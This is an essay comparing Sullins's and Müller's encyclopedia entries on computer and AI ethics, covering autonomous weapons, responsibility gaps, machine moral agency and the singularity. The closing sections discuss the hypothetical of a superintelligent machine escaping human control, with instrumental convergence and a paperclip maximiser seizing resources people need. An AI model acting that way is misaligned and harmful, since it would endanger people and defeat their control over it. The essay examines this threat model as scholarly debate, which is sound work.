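The entry's evidence mixes up remotely controlled and autonomous weapons. Sullins says that robotic weapons have killed many soldiers and civilians, and in 2018 he added a reference to a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan. People flew those drones by remote control and decided when to fire. The deaths are relevant to the ethics of killing from a distance, but they are little evidence of what would happen if machines chose the targets.

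### The case for military robots

Sullins says many ethicists cautiously accept automated warfare, provided that it improves conduct in war. In 2012, he described this improvement in terms of "just warfare practices". In the revision, he specifies that robots might reduce civilian and military casualties or help soldiers obey the law of war. He cites his own work and that of Patrick Lin and colleagues, who wrote a report on the subject for the US Navy in 2008.

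Ronald Arkin made the most detailed case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which Sullins lists in his bibliography but does not discuss. Arkin begins with the poor record of human soldiers. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin argues that a robot does not get frightened or want revenge, and that it can wait before firing because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it.

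Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a component that checks each proposed attack against the law of war and the mission's orders, and blocks any attack that would violate either. Arkin argues that such a robot could save lives by behaving better than soldiers do, though he does not expect it to behave perfectly.

A governor can apply its rules only to the facts it has. Like the bank's program, a weapon could lack the one fact that mattered and mistake a wedding party for a group of fighters. Arkin can correctly reply that soldiers make such mistakes too. Whether weapons would make fewer of them would have to be tested under conditions like those of a real war, where the enemy is trying to deceive the machine.

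Even if the governor worked well, that would not by itself show that armies should use autonomous weapons. An army could put the same device on a weapon that a soldier controls, so that an attack went ahead only if the soldier ordered it and the device allowed it. The survey from Iraq is a reason to check soldiers' decisions, but not to remove the soldiers. To justify full autonomy, Arkin needs a further reason, such as the speed of combat or the loss of radio contact, and those reasons mainly concern military advantage.

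### The case against them

Sullins cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro as critics of autonomous weapons. He mentions the risk to civilians in both versions of the entry, and in 2018 he added the worry that governments will start wars more easily if robots take most of the risk.

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey has long argued that robots cannot do either reliably. A camera may detect a rifle, but a farmer may carry one to protect his animals, and a fighter who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. Deciding whether harm is excessive is harder still, since no instrument can measure military advantage against civilian lives.

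Part of this objection depends on the state of technology. AI systems recognise objects and interpret scenes far better than they did when Sharkey first raised the objection, and they may keep improving. The objection is also stronger where there are more civilians. A weapon that attacks only warships in the open sea will meet few of them, whereas one that targets people in a city will meet them constantly. Sharkey's argument is therefore a strong reason to keep autonomous weapons out of cities, but a weaker reason to ban them everywhere.

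The argument about starting wars becomes stronger as the machines improve, because a government that can fight without losing its own soldiers has one less reason to avoid fighting. But remotely controlled drones have this effect too, and so did bombers that flew above the reach of enemy guns. The argument counts against any technology that protects one side's soldiers, including body armour, which few people would want to ban. Lower risks might also persuade a government to stop a massacre it would otherwise have ignored. Asaro's worry is a good reason for parliaments to control decisions to use force, but it is not specific to autonomous weapons.

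Sullins leaves out Robert Sparrow's objection in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly take the blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Sparrow argued that the weapon's programmers may not have been able to predict what it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine is pointless. Himma's point about shame and punishment supports the last step. The earlier steps are more doubtful, because a commander who releases a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable has already done something blameworthy. Armies could hold commanders responsible for that choice, much as the law holds people responsible for reckless driving.

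### Sullins's own view of robotic weapons

Sullins says little about his own views in the entry, and he lists neither of his two most relevant papers. In *RoboWarfare* (2010), he examined the claim that robots could be more ethical than people on the battlefield, comparing research on soldiers' conduct with roboticists' promises. In *An Ethical Analysis of the Case for Robotic Weapons Arms Control* (2013), he discussed the campaign by Sharkey, Asaro and others for limits on such weapons.

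In the 2013 paper, Sullins accepts that both sides have strong arguments and favours strict limits. He concludes that robotic weapons should help people make ethical choices in combat, and that a human must keep a clear role as the ethical decision maker. Designers and armies must also prevent the technology from dehumanising its users and victims. If they cannot meet these conditions, he thinks they should not develop the weapons.

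This position is firmer than the cautious acceptance he describes in the entry. It is consistent with his view that a robot could one day be a moral agent, since no existing weapon comes close to his conditions for agency. But "clear role" is ambiguous. It could mean that a person must approve every attack, which would exclude autonomous weapons in the narrower sense, or that a commander decides when to release a weapon, where it may go and what kinds of target it may hit. Governments disagree about much the same question.

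### The forecast and the UN talks

In 2012, Sullins wrote that military robots were mostly under remote control or only partly autonomous, and that they would become more autonomous because of "the necessities of modern warfare". He repeated this in 2018. Limited autonomous weapons already existed in 2012. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects. Warships also carried guns that could shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

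The trend since then has followed his prediction. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in 2020, and that these could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had killed someone without a human decision. The war in Ukraine has provided much more evidence. Both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots, so manufacturers have added software that keeps a drone on course to its target after the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

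The drones are more autonomous, as Sullins expected, but in most of these attacks a pilot still picks the target and the software completes the last part of the flight. Letting the software pick the target would be a small step, however, because software that can follow a tank can often find one too.

Sullins was less accurate about whether autonomy is necessary. Russia and Ukraine have also dealt with jamming by flying drones that trail a long optical fibre, so the pilot's commands don't need a radio signal. The fibre limits where the drone can go, but a person stays in control until impact. Militaries want weapons that keep working when the enemy jams the radio, but autonomy is only one way to build them, so governments have more choice than his forecast implies.

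Countries have been slow to regulate autonomous weapons, which they have discussed since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Sullins did not mention these talks in his 2018 revision. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest. This would meet Sharkey's objection where it is strongest without treating a ship's missile defences like a drone that targets people.

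In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The talks under the convention work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. They had produced no treaty by the end of 2025. The negotiators were to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it should be legally binding, and report to a review conference in 2026.

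## Müller's AI ethics entry compared with Sullins's

On 30 April 2020, the encyclopedia published *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020), a 70-page survey by the philosopher Vincent Müller, then at the University of Leeds. It covers most of the topics in the later parts of Sullins's entry at much greater length. Müller has since rewritten it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *New in this Archive* (2026) dates the revision to 27 March 2026 and lists changes to the main text and bibliography. In the new version, Müller says that more work on the subject has probably appeared since early 2020 than in all the years before.

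### AI systems as objects and as subjects

Müller's 2020 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and AI systems as possible subjects with an ethics of their own. Most of the entry is about the tools, covering privacy, manipulation, opaque decisions, bias, people's relations with robots, employment and autonomous machines. The discussion of AI systems as subjects covers machine ethics and artificial moral agents. The entry ends with superintelligence as a separate topic.

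This is close to the distinction between robot ethics and machine ethics. In the case of the blocked bank card, the anti-theft program is an object in the question of whether the bank should use it, and a subject in the question of whether the program itself did wrong.

Müller's division between AI systems as objects and as subjects works less well for moral patients. A machine that could suffer but not make choices would be more than a tool, yet it would have no ethics of its own. In 2020, Müller discussed robot rights under artificial moral agents, although such a machine would not be an agent. In 2026, he gave moral status its own heading, separate from agency, and stopped organising the article around objects and subjects.

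### What the entries share and what Müller adds

Sullins and Müller disagree about Plato's story of the king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. Sullins thinks the worry still applies to internet search. Müller lists it among concerns that turned out to be "predictably wrong" in both versions of his entry. He dismisses it too quickly. People with books have less need to memorise poems, and his own examples of well-founded concerns in the 2026 version include dependence on smartphones, which is much like the king's complaint.

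The two entries largely agree on privacy. Both describe free services that users get in exchange for their data, and both draw on Helen Nissenbaum. Müller uses her idea of "contextual integrity", which requires that information flow only in ways that suit the setting it came from. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

Müller also discusses the law, which is missing from Sullins's account of privacy. The European Union's data protection regulation of 2016 gives people rights over their data, but these are hard to use. Someone with a complaint must work out which company is legally responsible, prove what it did, find a court that will hear the case and get the judgment enforced. Technical protection may be more dependable. One method, differential privacy, adds a measured amount of random noise to a database's answers, so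 researchers can study a group without learning much about any one member. More noise gives better protection but less accurate answers, and designers can choose a balance between the two, which Sullins's "moral paradox" hardly allows for.

Müller's account of opaque decisions goes further than Sullins's. Sullins says that lenders and security agencies usually keep their programs secret. Müller adds that a program that learns from data may be opaque even to its programmers, who do not know which patterns it has used. A bank could publish the whole design of such a program and still be unable to tell the traveller why it refused the card. A law against secrecy would solve only the problem Sullins describes. In October 2026 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy added a separate entry on the epistemology of AI by Claus Beisbart, whose work on opacity Müller cites.

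Sullins worries that a program could mistake an innocent person for a terrorist, but only Müller asks whether such mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. In 2020, he gave the example of a recruitment program that Amazon abandoned in 2017 because it discriminated against women, presumably because it had learned from the company's past hiring. He also cited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It was right about 65 per cent of the time, no better than a group of ordinary people, and it wrongly classed black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than other defendants. Müller cut both examples in 2026, which leaves his discussion of bias rather abstract.

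Müller's entry also adds employment. Farming employed over 60 per cent of workers in Europe and North America in 1800 but about 5 per cent in the EU by 2010, and other work replaced the lost jobs. Müller asks whether new work will replace lost jobs again when machines take over thinking as well as physical labour. In 2020, he treated this mainly as a question about the future. By 2026, he considered the effect of AI on the labour market "clearly visible", though he thought AI was still adding to employment overall.

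### Moral agents and moral status

Sullins expected artificial moral agents eventually, or at least automated moral reasoning. Müller was more sceptical in 2020, and doubted that "machine ethics" had one consistent meaning. In its weaker versions, a machine can count as ethical even if it cannot reflect on what it does, which is less than people normally mean by having an ethics. The stronger versions may describe "a—currently—empty set".

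Müller used a classification that the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006. It has four types of machine agent.

| Type | What qualifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | What it does has good or bad effects | A robot that rides racing camels in place of a child |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built it to avoid bad effects | A safe autopilot |
| Explicit ethical agent | It works out what would be right | A program that estimates how much good each option would do |
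| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and can justify them | An average adult human |

The anti-theft program is an ethical impact agent, and it may be an implicit one if its engineers tried to limit wrongful refusals. It is not an explicit one, because it calculates the risk of theft but does not evaluate whether it would be right to leave a customer stranded. Moor's scheme is more informative than a simple division between agents and non-agents, but the last step, from explicit to full agent, is much larger than the others. Engineers can give a program a formula for comparing outcomes, but philosophers still disagree about whether a full agent would need consciousness.

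Müller's "empty set" does not contradict Sullins, because a set that is empty now may have members later. The more important disagreement is over whether anyone should try to build artificial moral agents. In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that machine ethicists had given inadequate reasons for building them, such as preventing harm and winning public trust, and that companies should not develop such machines for sale until someone offers better reasons. Müller cited them in 2020 for the narrower point that the reasons for creating robots with rights are ethically doubtful.

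Their challenge applies to Sullins, who argues that automated moral reasoning is possible and therefore worth studying, but says little about why anyone should want it. The challenge is strongest for machines with narrow jobs, such as lifts and most industrial robots, which can be safe without any moral reasoning. It is weaker for chatbots, because people ask them whether to report a colleague or move a parent into a nursing home, and even a refusal to answer can affect what those people do.

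Müller no longer cites the paper in 2026, but he cites a 2023 study by Christian Terwiesch, Lennart Meincke and Gideon Nave, who found that people valued ethical advice from AI about as highly as advice from a human. In that sense Sullins's 2018 forecast has come true, although people can value advice that is wrong.

The 2026 text in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces the remark about an empty set with a distinction between "thick" and "thin" agency. A thick moral agent meets four conditions:

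- it knows about the world;
- it can act in the world;
- it can act on reasons, especially on preferences it has reflected on;
- it can be moved by suffering or joy, which requires sentience.

A thin agent is "a thing that does something". The anti-theft program is a thin agent, and Müller says that machine ethics in the thin sense is the same as the ethics of design. Sullins's point that programmers create moral systems belongs to the ethics of design. It is a good reason to examine what programmers do, but it doesn't support the idea that their programs have duties.

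The fourth condition rules out the robots Sullins described in 2006. Müller includes it because, like Himma, he thinks a moral agent must be able to take praise and blame. Anyone who agrees with Semler that moral agency does not require consciousness will reject the condition, so the definition clarifies the dispute but cannot settle it.

Müller also reports in 2026 that the standard view that AI systems have no moral status of any kind "has come under pressure". Nearly all the pressure he describes concerns machines as moral patients, not as agents. David Gunkel and others want people to seriously consider whether robots should have rights. Some researchers fear that a conscious AI system could suffer, and have called for a moratorium on attempts to create one. These arguments are relevant to Gelernter's claim that nobody would have duties to an unconscious machine. They do not suggest that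 any machine has duties to people, so they give little support to Sullins's view of agency.

Mark Coeckelbergh has proposed a "relational" approach, on which how people relate to robots matters more than whether the robots really have rights. This is hard to accept as a general account of moral status, because slave owners treated other people as if they had no rights and were wrong about what those people were owed. The concern about suffering is better founded, because it depends on what the machine can feel rather than on how people treat it.

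### Weapons and responsibility gaps

Müller's view of autonomous weapons changed in emphasis between the two versions. In 2020, he wrote that they already existed for easily identified targets such as missiles, ships and tanks, "but not for human combatants". In 2026, he dropped that exception and added buildings to the targets. He also changed his reply to the objection that these weapons cannot obey the law of war. In 2020, he said that military ships are easy to tell from civilian ones, and that the objection shows only that armies should not use weapons that break the law. He now calls compliance "more of a technical issue". Recognising a ship may be a technical issue, but judging whether civilian deaths would be excessive is not.

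Müller's main addition is about politics. He sees a trend since 2020 towards accepting AI in warfare, and he writes that a total ban "now seems off the cards". People officially remain involved in decisions to attack, but he points out that they contribute less when software identifies the targets, especially if speed is crucial. His remark about a ban is a prediction about governments, not an argument against a ban. It also doesn't rule out the partial ban that the Red Cross has proposed or the strict limits that Sullins favoured in 2013.

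One of the cuts made the text misleading. In 2020, Müller described a small drone that could find and kill a particular person, and said that campaigners against killer robots had such cases in mind. In 2026, he removed the drone but kept the sentence about the campaigners. It now follows a sentence about remote-controlled weapons, which they are not campaigning against. Müller has also taken a side in this debate. Both versions cite his 2016 paper, *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, as making the case for autonomous weapons.

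Müller gives more attention than Sullins to "responsibility gaps", cases in which a machine does harm and neither the machine nor any person is responsible for it. The best-known argument about such gaps is Robert Sparrow's, which concerns war crimes. Müller replies that people do not assume somebody is responsible for every event. He and Thomas Simpson have argued that the real issue may be how a weapon distributes risk. On this approach, one should ask who is exposed to the risk, who benefits from it and who decides.

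These questions work well for the anti-theft program. The bank decides how cautious the program should be and saves money when it stops a thief. Customers benefit too, but a traveller bears most of the harm from a mistake, so the bank should at least provide a quick way to correct it. The approach is less satisfying after a wrongful killing. A fair distribution of risk might justify the decision to use a weapon, but the victim's family would still want someone to answer for the death. In 2026, Müller adds several authors who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, and leaves open whether AI challenges the usual ways of assigning responsibility or has only caused "temporary confusion".

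### The singularity

Sullins discusses the singularity briefly, as an example of accelerating change. He begins with Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that if such growth continued and spread to other technologies, people would eventually use them to become a new, posthuman species. Most of the philosophers Sullins mentions are critical. Mary Midgley thought that hopes of escaping the body through technology came from pseudoscience and a deep fear of death, and Sullins had found something quasi-religious in them. Floridi objects that components can shrink only so far before they melt. Nick Bostrom, by contrast, argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for people, if it is possible.

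The passage is inconsistent about Moore's observation. Sullins says the doubling is likely to continue, then quotes Floridi's statement that "Moore's Law no longer holds" as the simplest objection to Kurzweil. Floridi wrote this in 2016, so Sullins must have added it in the revision without changing the earlier sentence.

Floridi's objection is also weaker than Sullins thinks. Müller's 2020 entry cites an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. That is a 300,000-fold increase, while doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase. Much of the difference came from companies spending more on chips, which they can do even if chips stop shrinking. Spending cannot grow at that rate forever either, but machines might reach human ability before it slows.

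Müller uses a puzzle to show how badly people judge exponential growth. If someone's first step is one metre long and each later step is twice as long as the one before, thirty steps cover 2³⁰ − 1 metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres. That is nearly three times the distance to the Moon, the answer Müller gave in 2020. In 2026, he says that the walker would reach the Moon, which understates the result.

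The larger difference is that Sullins is concerned with whether technology will transform human beings, while Müller is concerned with whether machines will escape human control and perhaps kill everyone, a possibility Sullins never mentions. Sullins cites Bostrom as a defender of posthuman life, but his revision did not add Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is central to the debate Müller describes.

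The argument for this danger starts from I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. Bostrom adds the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The argument also assumes "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. A superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible might therefore take resources that people need to live, even if harming them is not its goal.

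Müller and Michael Cannon object that this argument relies on two ideas of intelligence. It assumes a machine that outdoes people at everything, which should include thinking about which goals are worth having, yet pursues paperclips without ever questioning that goal. This is a reasonable complaint about how some authors use the word "intelligence", but it does not remove the danger. A machine might understand every moral argument against its goal and pursue it anyway, as some intelligent criminals do. The objection is reassuring only if there is reason to think that moral understanding would change the machine's goal.

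Müller's tone became more urgent between the versions. In 2020, he wrote that it did not really matter whether a catastrophe came in 30, 300 or 3,000 years. In the 2026 version, the figures are 3, 30 and 3,000. The date may not affect how bad extinction would be, but it greatly affects what people should do. People with three years to prepare could not leave most of the work to later generations, as people with 3,000 years reasonably could.

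Müller also changed how he describes the critics. In 2020, he called it philosophically interesting to ask whether the singularity was just a "myth", and cited the same article by Floridi that Sullins quotes. In 2026, he cites that article as one of several that "tried to stop the discussion". He now adds an argument by Herman Cappelen and others that people who dismiss the danger rely on "survival stories" as speculative as the stories of destruction. Müller remains uncommitted, but thinks the discussion is worthwhile even for people who consider the risk very low. This position is much easier to defend than the view that a tiny chance of an enormous loss should outweigh every ordinary concern.

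### Was Sullins's entry an earlier survey?

Both of Müller's bibliographies include one work by Sullins, a 2012 paper on robots, love and sex. He cites it only in a list, to show that sex robots have become a mainstream topic. He does not cite Sullins's encyclopedia entry, although he cites other articles from the encyclopedia, including those on search engines and manipulation. Sullins's corrected entry later began to direct readers to Müller's. Müller and Sullins share many sources, such as Arkin on military robots, Floridi and Sanders on artificial agents and the 2008 report to the US Navy, which is enough to explain why their topics overlap.

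Müller said in 2026 that he had proposed his original ordering of the field "in the absence of a prior survey article or book". By 2018, Sullins's entry covered automated decisions, military robots, artificial moral agents and the singularity, but it is a survey of information technology rather than of AI ethics. Much of it is about privacy, social networks, games and malicious software. It has only a short section on AI as such and does not discuss algorithmic bias or unemployment.

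Müller's own references count more heavily against his claim. In 2020, he recommended three 2016 surveys of the ethics of robotics, which is half of his subject. He also cited *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that discusses a biased mortgage program, the moral status of machines and superintelligence in 19 pages. The chapter is a selective introduction, but it is closer to Müller's field than Sullins's entry is. Müller's claim is fair only if it means that nobody had surveyed the ethics of AI and robotics together on a similar scale.

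Müller also dates the first publications on robot ethics and machine ethics to the early 2000s, although Danielson's *Artificial Morality* came out before then and Wiener's warnings are even older. Sullins mentions both authors, so his entry is the better guide to the early history of the subject.
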